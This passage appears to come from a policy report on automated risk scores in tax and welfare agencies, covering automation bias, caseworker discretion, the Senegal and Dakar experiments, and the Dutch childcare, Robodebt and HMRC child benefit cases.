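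Having two people read each case for four minutes would take about 54 officials to cover 3,000 cases in a working day, so a tax agency could afford this only for actions such as garnishee orders and fraud penalties. A second AI model would be cheaper, but two models trained on the same past audits will share many errors, and a caseworker who sees both agree may feel more pressure to agree with them.

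Training is cheap but has a poor record. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the system's output, so general warnings about overreliance are unlikely to achieve much. Practice on a model's known errors, such as ten old cases with out-of-date registry entries, may work better because it teaches staff where to look. The evidence for this is indirect. The Allegheny hotline workers, who caught many wrong scores, had years of practice at reading the underlying records. The exercise should also include correct flags, so that it doesn't encourage algorithm aversion.

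### What caseworkers need from the organisation

A good review page won't help if managers judge caseworkers only by the money they assess, because closing a false flag then earns no credit. The agency should give equal credit for sound decisions to act and sound decisions not to, and have someone reread a sample of cases to judge whether the decisions were sound. It should not set a quota for overrides, because the right number depends on how many flags are wrong.

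Accountability seems to counteract some automation bias, as Zerilli and colleagues found. Caseworkers should have to answer for agreeing as well as for overriding.

Caseworkers also need the authority to stop an action without asking permission first. If the father's caseworker has to find a manager before releasing his refund, she may find it easier to let the audit go ahead. A supervisor could still reverse her decision later, with a written reason. An agency that denies caseworkers this authority may be acting carelessly and unlawfully. Zerilli and colleagues think that relying uncritically on an algorithm probably breaches the British rule against fettering discretion.

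A caseworker may not know whether the model counts a foster child, or whether a court order changes who can claim the credit. The agency should name one person who understands the model and another who knows the law to answer such questions, and pause any action against the taxpayer until they do.

The model expert also needs to hear about repeated faults, because an override corrects only one case. If five caseworkers report old registry entries in a week, the expert should be able to suspend that reason for flagging people while someone investigates. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) takes this wider view of a tool that helps Dutch caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare. The researchers used a safety engineering method that looks for failures of control across the whole organisation instead of blaming the official who makes the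 final decision. Eight participants from a municipality, ombudsmen's offices and civil society groups helped them map who controlled what. The maps revealed hazards missing from the city's public register of algorithms, including declining performance and people being unable to contest a wrong decision.

### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, doubts that improvements of this kind justify relying on human reviewers. He examined 41 policies and policy documents on government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some require that officials keep their discretion, and the strictest require "meaningful" oversight without defining the term.

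He first argues that people are bad at reviewing an algorithm's advice, because they follow it when it is wrong and reject it when it is right. Police in London judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and several studies found them harsher towards Black defendants than white ones with the same risk score.

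He also argues that the reviewer makes a faulty system look safe. Leaders can praise the algorithm's precision when they introduce it, then blame its failures on the reviewers, junior staff who had no say in the design. Revenue NSW's traffic-light approvals, which the agency added instead of getting legal advice, fit this description well.

Green also argues that if leaders don't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it. Likewise, if it ignores something essential, they should add the missing factor or stop using it. He applies similar reasoning to *State v. Loomis* (2016), where the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green argues that a score is useless if it never changes a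 sentence, but that if it does, it raises all the worries that led the court to insist on discretion.

The same dilemma seems to apply to a score that appears only after the caseworker has formed a view. A score can avoid the dilemma and still be useful by prompting someone to look harder at the case, as it may have done in the Colorado child-protection trial. This use still exposes people to the model's errors, but a wrong score leads to a second look instead of deciding the case.

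An agency also cannot add every missing factor to a model. The father's school letter, for example, arrived after the score, so no training data could have included it. Green would reply that people who are given a score put too much weight on whatever it measures, and several experiments support him. The case page is meant to limit this effect by having the reviewer answer questions about the facts first, but nobody has tested whether that would work in a tax office.

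Zerilli and colleagues accept much of the same evidence but draw a different conclusion. Where a system is substantially better than people at a task, they would bar staff from interfering with its output, leaving staff free to concentrate on matters that need judgement or empathy. This makes sense for adding up the figures on a return. It is harder to apply to risk scores, because a model may predict audit results better than any caseworker and still have no data on the taxpayer's rent. A workable division is to stop caseworkers from re-estimating the score by instinct, but let them reject a flag on the basis of a document or choose a gentler action in light of the person's circumstances.

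Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight, which would not remove people or ban algorithms altogether. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the proposed human review works, and the public would have to be able to examine and approve that justification. A tax agency would object that publishing its methods helps people evade detection. It could keep the rules and thresholds confidential and still publish how many wrong flags its caseworkers caught in a trial. If they caught few, Green's argument against relying on human review would fully apply to that system.

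### What the EU AI Act asks about automation bias

The AI Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025). Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to "remain aware" that they may follow the output automatically or trust it too much. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output.

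This duty probably won't apply to most tax scoring. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) confirm that it doesn't apply to compliance checks that "are not punitive in nature". It will apply to uses such as criminal investigation, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027. The same regulation weakened a general duty on staff training, so organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it. An agency outside the Act could still adopt Article 14 as its own standard.

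Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that anyone could enforce the Act's wording on automation bias. The duty concerns awareness, which is a state of mind, and providers may think that adding a warning to the manual is enough to meet it. The Act also places the explicit duty on the system's provider, although the bias is partly caused by workload and working conditions, which the organisation using the system controls. One bad decision seldom proves bias, and for many decisions nobody knows what the right answer was. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could check the time stamps on decisions for signs of inattention.

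They also warn that, because Article 14 mentions only excessive trust, a supplier may design a system in a way that leads reviewers to reject too much of its advice. In tax, officials could then miss fraud or dismiss a model's correct warning that a debtor is vulnerable.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose reading Article 14 as requiring measures that work, and having the technical standards under the Act refer to current research. Testing each review process for bias might be ideal, but they expect little willingness to pay for it. A tax agency is better placed than most organisations to do this testing. Auditors can often establish whether a return was right, so the agency can build tests from finished cases, and it can compare each caseworker's provisional view with the final decision. An agency that develops its own model is also responsible for both the model's design and the caseworkers'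 workload.

Passing such a test would not settle whether a decision is automated under data protection law. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a decision can comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still count as automated under the *SCHUFA* ruling.

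## How much discretion to give caseworkers

A caseworker who has time to read the file and the authority to stop an action still needs to know how far they may depart from the standard response, and in which direction. Wide discretion lets them cancel a late-filing penalty for someone who was in hospital, but it also lets them refuse to cancel it for another person in the same situation because that person was rude on the phone.

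### The dispute over discretion

The political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the classic account of officials like these in his 1980 book *Street-Level Bureaucracy*. Lipsky argued that the daily decisions of teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public add up to the policy people experience. These workers need discretion because nobody can write instructions for every human situation. But they also have more cases than they can handle, so they ration their attention, rely on stereotypes and favour people who are easy to help. In a tax office, those might be people who send a neat letter with every receipt attached.

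When software takes over routine cases, these choices pass from caseworkers to the people who design the system. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, two Dutch scholars of public administration, described this shift in a 2002 article on the handling of student grants and traffic fines in the Netherlands. At Revenue NSW, for instance, somebody had to decide that banks should leave debtors $447.70 and not $600, a choice that affected far more people than any caseworker's decision could.

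An agency can give caseworkers limited discretion. Kenneth Culp Davis, an American legal scholar, argued in *Discretionary Justice* (1969) that agencies should confine officials' discretion, structure how they use it, and check the results.

A little arithmetic shows when discretion is more accurate than a rule. Suppose the right penalty in a case is *r* + *u*, where *r* depends on facts in the agency's records and *u* on circumstances that the records miss. If *u* averages zero, a rule that always charges *r* has an average squared error equal to the variance of *u*. An official who learns the circumstances avoids that error but adds their own, with an average of *b* (bias) and a variance of *v* (inconsistency). Discretion is more accurate when

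Var(*u*) > *b*² + *v*

If unrecorded circumstances typically shift the right penalty by $300, the left side is 90,000. If officials are $100 too lenient on average and typically stray by another $200, the right side is 50,000, so discretion is better. If they stray by $400 instead, the right side is 170,000, so the rule is better. Officials who are too lenient with one group and too harsh with another may have a *b* of zero, so the average can hide unfairness.

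### Choosing audits in Senegal

Until 2018, Senegal's tax inspectors chose every firm to audit. They tended to avoid small firms and recently audited ones, but followed no formula. The tax administration then used a risk score to choose half of the firms in its annual audit programme. *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr, 2018), the trial's public registration, describes the design. Inspectors chose their firms first, without seeing the algorithm's selections, and the researchers then selected the same number of firms with the highest risk scores. The programme had 317 full audits, in which a team visits the firm, and 798 desk audits by single inspectors. About a quarter of the desk audits were of randomly chosen firms.

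The score combined ten indicators, according to *How to Target Enforcement at Scale* (2022), an early draft of the results by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues. Four compared a firm's tax returns with outside records, such as customs data and government contracts. The other six compared the firm with similar firms, for example on profit margin. The researchers gave more weight to mismatches with outside records, because a low margin may only mean a bad year. They avoided machine learning because they wanted inspectors to understand the score and because they had few digitised audit results to train a model on.

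The inspectors chose better than the algorithm. The current World Bank version of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the audits the algorithm selected were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than those the inspectors selected, and detected 47 percent less evasion. The algorithm's audits were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

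The direction of the gap is more certain than its size, which has changed a lot between versions. The 2022 draft, which relied on partial records, found similar amounts of evasion under both methods. Brockmeyer reported the same in a later abstract, adding that the algorithm's audits were faster and needed fewer staff. In an earlier 2025 version, Bachas and colleagues put the shortfall at 89 percent. The 47 percent figure also appears in the World Bank's record of the data and code, Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues (2026), *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*. Two reviewers at the bank reran the code and reproduced every table and figure in the main text (Reyes Retana and Smith, 2026, *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, a report with the same title as the paper). This makes a computing error unlikely, but it doesn't test the researchers' choice of method.

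Some of the shortfall may come from how inspectors treated the cases. Their lists labelled every case they had not chosen as "New methods", and the researchers could not make inspectors follow the suggested order. In the 2022 draft, Bachas and colleagues found that inspectors were less likely to open the algorithm's cases even when the firms were similar in size. The firms inspectors picked also had about 53 percent more turnover than those the algorithm picked, and bigger firms usually have more tax to find.

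The researchers also tested whether inspectors did better when they knew what had raised a firm's score. For some randomly chosen desk audits, inspectors received the firm's three main risk indicators. For others, they also received a spreadsheet with four years of the firm's tax and third-party data. For the rest, they received nothing extra. According to the 2022 draft, the information made inspectors more likely to start an audit but had no measurable effect on what they found. That result is preliminary, but an agency shouldn't assume that giving caseworkers a list of reasons will improve their decisions. Experienced inspectors may already have known most of what was on the list.

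### Valuing property in Dakar

A second experiment with the same tax administration had the opposite result. *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026), a working paper from Britain's Institute for Fiscal Studies, examines Senegal's first digital property tax census. The tax depends on a property's yearly rental value, which the government rarely knows because most rental agreements are informal.

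The researchers randomly divided 94 neighbourhoods of the capital, with more than 41,600 properties, into two groups. In 47 neighbourhoods, officials asked occupants about the rent or used their own judgement. In the other 47, officials entered 18 features visible from the street, such as the state of the fence, and a formula combined these with the property's location and size. The officials did not see the result. The researchers also applied a simpler formula to the second group, without the officials' entries:

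ln(value) = α + β ln(built area) + γ(floors) + neighbourhood effect

The researchers fitted both formulas to licensed assessors' valuations of 4,916 properties. They compared all three methods with the assessors' values for 2,289 properties.

| | Officials' judgement | Formula with officials' entries | Formula without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, compared with officials' judgement | – | 45% smaller | 56% smaller |
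| Average spread of tax rates, as a share of the median rate | 143% | 60% | 46% |
| Median tax rate on the cheapest fifth (4.4% by law) | 3.8% | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Median tax rate on the most expensive fifth (8.6% by law) | 1.7% | 5.2% | 6.6% |

When officials used their own judgement, owners of expensive properties paid a lower rate than owners of cheap ones, and similar properties got very different bills. The identity of the visiting official explained 34 percent of the variation in errors, compared with 9 percent under the formula that used officials' entries. The simpler formula did best, partly because officials often entered features wrongly. A World Bank summary of the experiment gives the type of cladding as an example.

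Knebelmann and colleagues used the assessors' values both to fit the formulas and to judge them, which is a reasonable concern. They got almost the same results on properties they had not used for fitting. When they instead fitted the formulas to values from surveys of owners and tenants, the advantage was in the same direction but less certain.

The officials mainly lacked knowledge of expensive property. When the researchers showed them a photograph of an expensive building, the officials' estimates averaged 31 percent of its market value. They had no chance of a bribe in that exercise, so corruption can't explain the error. A fact sheet about local property values did not help, and officials did not improve with experience.

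They were also lenient towards some owners, based on a rough stereotype of who was poor. They valued the same photographed property about 31 percent lower when the researchers described its owner as retired instead of employed, although retired owners did not appear to have lower incomes or cheaper homes in the surveys. About 42 percent of them disagreed that it was fair to tax a retired owner.

The formula could overtax people with little money, because it overvalued the typical property in the cheapest fifth by about 24 percent, while officials undervalued it by 17 percent. Officials were less accurate than the formula even for these properties, but the gap was smaller when they had met the owner. Knebelmann and colleagues suggest that a government worried about overtaxing cheap homes could have officials value the bottom fifth and use the formula for the rest. But the formula would have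 to predict which homes belong in the bottom fifth, and it would miss 17 percent of them.

### Whether taxpayers accepted the formula

In a 2025 survey of almost 4,000 property owners, 50 percent preferred the algorithm for the region and 44.5 percent preferred it for their own property. Support was 37 percent among owners of the cheapest fifth of properties and 58 percent among owners of the most expensive fifth, even though the algorithm raised the second group's bills most.

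The researchers also showed owners a hypothetical tax bill and asked whether they would pay it. Halving the bill raised the share who said yes by about 10 percentage points, but telling owners that an algorithm had calculated the bill made no clear difference. After the researchers explained that the formula usually gives similar properties similar bills, mentioning the algorithm raised the share by 2.9 points, which is weak evidence of a real effect.

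Knebelmann and colleagues conclude that the government need not expect a backlash. Their conclusion is supported by total payments, which were 15 percent higher in neighbourhoods billed using the simpler formula. Visits, complaints and appeals together involved only about 4 percent of properties. But the explanation owners heard didn't mention that the formula overvalues cheap homes. The owners most exposed to that error already liked the formula least, and they might have liked it even less if they had known.

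### Why the two results differ

| | Choosing audits | Valuing property |
|---|---|---|
| Known right answers | Few digitised results, from firms that inspectors had chosen | 4,916 professional valuations across the city |
| Data on each case | Outside records for about 28% of firms | Location for every plot and built area for 93% |
| Officials | Skilled inspectors who specialise by sector or area | Temporary staff with four days' training |
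| Work after the algorithm's choice | Up to a year, by inspectors who know they did not choose the case | None |
| What the taxpayer can hide | Sales and income | Very little, since a satellite can see the building |

The experiments differ in all these ways at once, so they can't show which difference matters most. Data probably mattered a lot. In the 2022 draft, the risk score was better than inspectors at finding evaders among firms with outside records and worse among the others. Bachas and colleagues estimate that even a machine-learning algorithm would have raised detected evasion only moderately, which suggests that the score's simplicity was not the main problem.

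Incentives may explain why some audits never took place. The trial's registration includes an inspector bonus in an audit's financial yield, so inspectors may have had reason to start with the firms they expected to yield most. General hostility to algorithms is a less likely reason, because about 80 percent of inspectors favoured data-driven selection in a survey that Knebelmann and colleagues cite. To separate the effect of the choice of firm from that of the inspector's effort, the tax administration could repeat the trial without telling inspectors who had chosen each case.

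One argument for discretion is that the records often leave out facts that matter to a taxpayer's hardship, as they did for many of the firms. But a caseworker with little training may judge hardship as badly as the temporary staff judged expensive buildings, and may likewise assume that a pensioner is poor.

An agency can also show officials a score and leave the decision to them. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 4,752 child-protection referrals in Northampton County, in the United States. When supervisors could see a score, more of the children at highest predicted risk received services or went into foster care, with little change for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities grew. Like Grimon and Mills, they found that a score can improve decisions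 even when officials still make them.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents an advance towards childcare and worked out the final amount later. Parents had to pay part of the cost themselves and keep proof. From 2013, a risk model chose which applications officials checked by hand. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), those officials were not told why a score was high. An official who doesn't know this can't tell whether a missing invoice or the parent's nationality raised the score, and has to look for anything that might be wrong.

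The authority read the law as all or nothing, so parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share lost the whole year's benefit, even if the gap was small. Suppose a family's childcare cost €10,000, the benefit covered 90 percent, and the parents could prove only €800 of their own €1,000. With the €9,000 of benefit, they had proof of €9,800 in costs. Under a proportionate calculation, they would be entitled to 90 percent of that, or €8,820, and would repay €180. Under the authority's reading, they owed the full €9,000.

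The authority also refused ordinary payment plans to parents it labelled as having acted with intent or gross negligence. Parents who appealed often lost, because the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law for years. In October 2019 the court reversed its position and held that the same law let officials weigh the consequences for the family. On that reading, the law had never required the all-or-nothing approach that officials had treated as compulsory.

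Officials in the scandal had a good deal of discretion at the start of the process, when they could investigate a family, demand more documents and stop the payments. Once they had found a fault, however, they had no way to reduce the repayment. Both the early discretion and the later lack of it worked against the families, though the scandal is usually told as a case of too little discretion.

The Dutch have since changed both the law and the organisation. The tax authority stopped using the risk model in 2020. Laws passed that year added a hardship clause and allowed officials to reduce disproportionate repayments. In 2021 the government separated the benefits office from the tax authority, and the data protection regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its discriminatory use of nationality data. Nearly 70,000 people applied for compensation, and by 2025 the government had recognised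 more than 40,000 of them as victims. Recognised victims receive at least €30,000. The government was still processing claims in 2026.

A parliamentary inquiry warned in February 2024 that something similar could happen again. In 2026 the benefit was still paid in advance and corrected later, so an honest mistake could leave a family in debt. In 2025 the government was planning to pay childcare providers directly from 2029. Direct payment would prevent many of these debts, which would protect parents better than relying on a caseworker to forgive them.

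### Rules for overriding the standard action

An agency can give caseworkers more freedom to be lenient than to be strict, or the reverse. None of the experiments above compared such rules, so the case for either rests mainly on reasoning. Under either rule, some taxpayers may also be treated less leniently than others in the same position.

| Rule | How leniency can become unequal | How to test for it |
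|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers may soften an action alone but need a second signature to harden it | Some people never get the softer action | Reread a random sample of cases in which the caseworker left the standard action in place |
| Caseworkers may choose within a set range | One group usually gets the top of the range and another the bottom | Compare average reductions in similar cases |
| Caseworkers may depart only on listed grounds | Some people don't know which facts to mention, or can't prove them | Phone a sample of people who gave no ground and ask about each one |
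| A panel decides hard cases | Caseworkers refer some people and not others | Have the panel read some cases that nobody referred |

One option is to let caseworkers soften a decision on their own but require a second signature to make it harsher. This rule would have helped the Dutch families, since one official could have reduced a demand but could not have stopped a family's payments alone. It doesn't guarantee equal treatment, however. Suppose two towns each have 200 debtors in serious hardship, and caseworkers pause collection for 160 of them in one town and 100 in the other. No case needed a second signature, because no decision was made harsher, but 60 more people in the second town face enforcement.

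Letting caseworkers soften decisions freely also makes it easier for them to do favours for friends or take bribes. Caseworkers should therefore not handle the cases of people they know, and writing off a large debt should also need a second signature. Pausing collection needs fewer safeguards because the taxpayer still owes the money.

A tax agency can let caseworkers set penalties within a fixed range. If the usual penalty is $1,000 and a caseworker may charge anything from $600 to $1,000, the penalties for two people with the same case can differ by at most $400. The range also limits the damage when a caseworker ignores good advice. But someone who was in a coma on the filing date should pay nothing, so caseworkers need a way to send exceptional cases to someone with wider powers.

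A list of grounds reminds staff of illness, bereavement and disasters, and discourages them from inventing others. In Dakar, 11 percent of officials wrongly thought that single mothers qualified for a tax rebate. The list should end with "another reason of similar weight" to cover anything it leaves out and to comply with the legal rule against fettering discretion.

The agency also has to decide whether a listed ground permits leniency or requires it. If it only permits leniency, two people with the same hospital letter may get different answers. For common and easily verified grounds, the agency should require a minimum amount of leniency, such as a three-month pause after a hospital stay, and let caseworkers add to it.

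Hard cases can go to a panel of three people who judge independently and average their answers. Their decisions will be more consistent than one person's, with a third of the variance if their errors are unrelated. Averaging does not reduce a bias they share, so three officials who all assume that pensioners are poor will be as lenient towards them as one would. A panel that spends 20 minutes on a case uses an hour of staff time. It suits cases such as a ruinous penalty that no listed ground covers. Taxpayers or their advisers should be able to ask for a panel themselves, so that access doesn't depend on the caseworker's sympathy.

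The agency can also test any of these rules with the method from the photograph exercise. It gives caseworkers invented files that are identical except for one detail, such as the taxpayer's name, age or occupation, which it varies at random. Suppose caseworkers pause collection in 70 of 100 files about a retired teacher and 45 of 100 about a young labourer with the same income, illness and debt. That difference of 25 percentage points is too large to plausibly be due to chance. The agency should tell staff that it runs such tests, but not which files are invented.

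A combination of caseworker discretion, second signatures and panel review would suit most tax agencies. Caseworkers could, on their own, pause or soften an action up to a set amount and give the required minimum on listed grounds. They would need a second signature for anything harsher than the standard action. A panel would decide on exceptions. If caseworkers keep making the same exception, the agency should turn it into a rule, so that people no longer need a sympathetic caseworker to benefit from it.

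## Telling the taxpayer and hearing the answer

Caseworkers need the relevant facts to use their discretion well, and the taxpayer often knows facts that the agency's records lack. For example, a father knows which month his daughter moved in, and a café owner knows that takings fell because roadworks closed the street. Asking the taxpayer usually takes less work than investigating, and the agency can use a good answer to correct its records as well as its decision.

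Taxpayers also have an interest in the outcome, so an agency can't accept every explanation. But it can usually check a specific one. If a father replies that his daughter has lived with him since April, a caseworker can ask for a school letter. If a taxpayer doesn't reply, the agency should not treat the silence as an admission.

### Eight steps before an adverse action

Before taking money or refusing a claim, the agency should:

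1. Tell the person what it is considering, how much money is involved and when it might act.
2. Set out the facts behind its concern, with the source and date of each.
3. Ask a question the person can answer from their own knowledge, and name a document or two that would settle it.
4. Allow at least 28 days for a reply, and more on request.
5. Name someone who can discuss the case, with a direct phone number.
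6. Halt the action when a reply arrives, until a caseworker has considered it.
7. Send a decision with reasons that deal with what the person said.
8. Explain how to appeal and by what date.

An agency that asks people to "substantiate entitlement" makes them guess what it doubts. Most parents could immediately answer a specific question such as "Did Ella live with you for more than half of last year?"

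Honest taxpayers can miss a short deadline. Suppose an agency dates a letter 1 March and asks a father for documents within 14 days. The letter arrives on the 6th, he contacts his child's school on the 8th, and the school takes a week to reply. He gets the school's letter on the 15th, the day of the deadline, and still has to send it to the agency.

The pause in step 6 should begin when the reply reaches the agency by any route, even if nobody has opened it. It should apply to every team, so that collection staff don't take the disputed sum from the person's next refund. It should last until the agency has sent its decision and the person has had time to appeal. The agency shouldn't charge interest for its own delay. Sending the same papers again need not restart the pause, because some people would use repeat submissions to put off paying indefinitely.

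If someone is about to move money abroad, the agency may have to freeze the disputed amount before giving notice, but it should have specific evidence of the risk and hear the person within days.

### How Robodebt made people disprove their debts

From about July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest settlement, describes the method. The department took a person's income from tax office records, spread it evenly over the period it covered, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. If the figures differed, the person had to explain why. If they didn't provide enough information, the department decided they owed a debt.

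Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the next 13. She correctly reports that she is earning nothing. The tax office's records show that she earned $26,000 that year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. In this invented example, the full benefit is $550 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150. Someone earning $1,000 a fortnight would get $125, so the software calculates that the department overpaid her by $425 a fortnight, or $5,525 in all, although she owes nothing.

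Averaging income is reliable only for people with steady earnings, but many people claim benefits because their earnings have stopped. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed government data for the later inquiry, warned about this flaw in 2017, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

The woman could clear herself with her old payslips, if she still had them. Before Robodebt, the department's staff gathered much of the evidence. In a passage republished by the advocacy group Self-Employed Australia, the Royal Commission into the scheme found that compliance officers used to talk to recipients, read their files and use legal powers to get information from employers before deciding whether a debt existed. Under Robodebt, the department could raise a debt from tax data that neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed.

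The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly $4,100 each, and recovered about $751 million from about 381,000 of them. It could deduct money from people's later benefits, keep their tax refunds or take money from their bank accounts, so the amount recovered is not evidence that they accepted the debts.

### What the Royal Commission found, and the settlements

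The Royal Commission reported in July 2023. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Albanese quotes its best-known conclusion, that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The court judgment shows how early officials knew of the problem. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services were concerned that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required the use of actual fortnightly income. In a February 2015 briefing, ministers were told that new legislation would be needed. By March, the proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was necessary and, falsely, that the way of assessing income would not change.

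Some people appealed, and the tribunal that heard welfare cases repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt, but the department kept using it on everyone else. When an agency loses an appeal on a point that affects thousands of other people, it has to correct their debts too. Better letters would have helped some people find their payslips, but would not have given the government a legal basis for debts calculated only by averaging.

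The first class action settlement, approved in June 2021, provided $112 million, which Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes as interest for certain group members, including legal costs. Documents that came out through the Royal Commission then supported the more serious claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026 the court approved a second settlement of up to $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation.

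About 125,000 people have registered, and the total cost to the government now exceeds $2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). People who lost money to a debt based wholly on averaging can take a fixed $1,750 without providing evidence, or apply for an individual assessment, which may pay more. If a Robodebt contributed to someone's death, relatives and others close to that person can claim for psychiatric illness. Services Australia expects to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and the first individual payments in mid-2028, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*.

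The new settlement pays nothing to people who replied to the department's letters with details of their income and whose debts the department calculated from those details instead of from averages.

### HMRC's child benefit suspensions

HMRC also pays child benefit. In 2025 it stopped payments to 23,794 claimants because travel records suggested they had left the UK, and then asked them to prove they lived there. The Home Office, which supplied the records, had advised HMRC that they could not establish residence on their own, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). The records could include people who had cancelled a flight shortly before leaving. They also left out ferries and trains, so a parent who flew out and came home by ferry might seem never to have returned.

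HMRC had allowed for this in a 2024 pilot. Experienced staff first checked its payroll tax system, PAYE, for signs that the person was still employed in Britain. This check removed 12 percent of the matches before HMRC contacted anyone. HMRC then planned a larger rollout, but the experienced staff weren't available in time, so it used temporary staff. It decided that the check was too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process, after the payments had stopped. A ministerial answer published by UK Parliament (2025) gave streamlining as the reason, but HMRC later told the auditors that the main reason was staffing.

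| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, August to October 2025 | Second rollout, from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll check | Before contact | After payments stopped | Before contact |
| Period of travel searched | 12 months | Five years, by mistake | Not stated |
| Routes covered | Flights | Flights | Flights, ferries and Channel Tunnel trains |
| Payments | Stopped at once | Stopped at once | Continue for a month while the claimant replies |
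| Letter | Six pages | 14 pages and more than 70 questions for travellers to much of Europe | Simpler forms |

HMRC asked claimants for return tickets, a school letter, bank statements and a summary from their doctor. In *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*, one father told The Detail that he worked at a Tesco supermarket, so he could hardly be living in Austria. HMRC's own payroll records would have shown his job.

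Most of the families were entitled to the money. By late July 2026, when only about 100 cases remained open, HMRC had confirmed around 14,400 claimants as eligible and found about 9,300, or 39 percent, ineligible, its chief executive told Parliament's Treasury Committee (Marks, 2026). In Northern Ireland, where people can fly out and return through Dublin and across the land border, 744 of the 826 claimants were eligible.

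The 39 percent may still include some people who were entitled to the benefit, because HMRC also ended the claims of people who didn't reply. The share was 41 percent in February and fell as HMRC closed more cases and reconsidered some decisions. On the other hand, according to the National Audit Office, HMRC thought the rate was lower than in the pilot because it had started letting people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents. If so, some ineligible people may have kept the benefit.

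### Why HMRC stopped the money first

HMRC found claimants ineligible in 61 percent of the pilot's enquiries, and took this to confirm that it should suspend payments at once. It also argued in an internal report that suspension would prompt people to get in touch, according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. It probably would for people who notice the missing money and are able to respond. HMRC had invited claimants to phone interviews during the pilot, but few took part.

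A month's notice would have cost little by comparison. At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children receives £44.95 a week, or about £195 a month. If all 9,300 ineligible claimants had two children, paying them for another month would have cost about £1.8 million, some of which HMRC could have recovered. That is about 3 percent of the £60 million that HMRC says the first rollout saved. With notice, the 14,400 eligible families could have replied while they were still being paid.

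HMRC noticed the trouble from calls about the enquiries, which rose from 132 in one week of mid-September to 3,205 in the last week of October. Complaints about child benefit as a whole did not increase. HMRC then stopped opening cases, apologised, gave people four more weeks and set up a dedicated team to answer calls. It also trained the temporary staff to do a simpler payroll check. By mid-November this had led HMRC to restore 5,327 payments automatically, using evidence it already held, so an agency should search its own records before asking anyone for proof.

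HMRC backdated the payments it restored. By April 2026 it had also paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, an average of about £63 each. HMRC cited the low level of compensation as a sign of how claimants had fared, but people had to show financial loss or distress to get it, and many may not have applied.

Under the new process, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries by late July 2026 and closed about 650. It found the claimant ineligible in almost half of the closed enquiries. This share may well rise as more enquiries close. In the first rollout, HMRC had found the claimant ineligible in only 8 percent of the cases closed by the end of December, because it took longer to confirm that someone was not entitled than to confirm that they were.

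HMRC told the auditors that it did not automate these decisions, since staff interpreted the evidence and suspended each payment. But this did little to protect the families, because the staff lacked the one check most likely to clear them.

### What the agency must disclose about a score

Neither Robodebt nor the child benefit exercise depended on a complicated model, so both agencies could have explained their concern in a sentence. A machine-learning score is harder to explain. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on what people can demand to know. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment.

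The Court held that the person was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from their data. Neither a formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because most people could not understand them. The Court suggested that explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. National law cannot automatically rule out disclosure whenever a trade secret is at stake.

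The right covers automated decisions, which after the *SCHUFA* ruling can include a score that someone else relies on heavily. It does not automatically apply to a tax score that a caseworker properly reviews. The GDPR also lets countries pass laws restricting access to information where this is necessary and proportionate to protect important interests, including taxation. Germany's Fiscal Code, for instance, prohibits publishing details of the tax offices' risk systems if doing so could endanger equal and lawful taxation.

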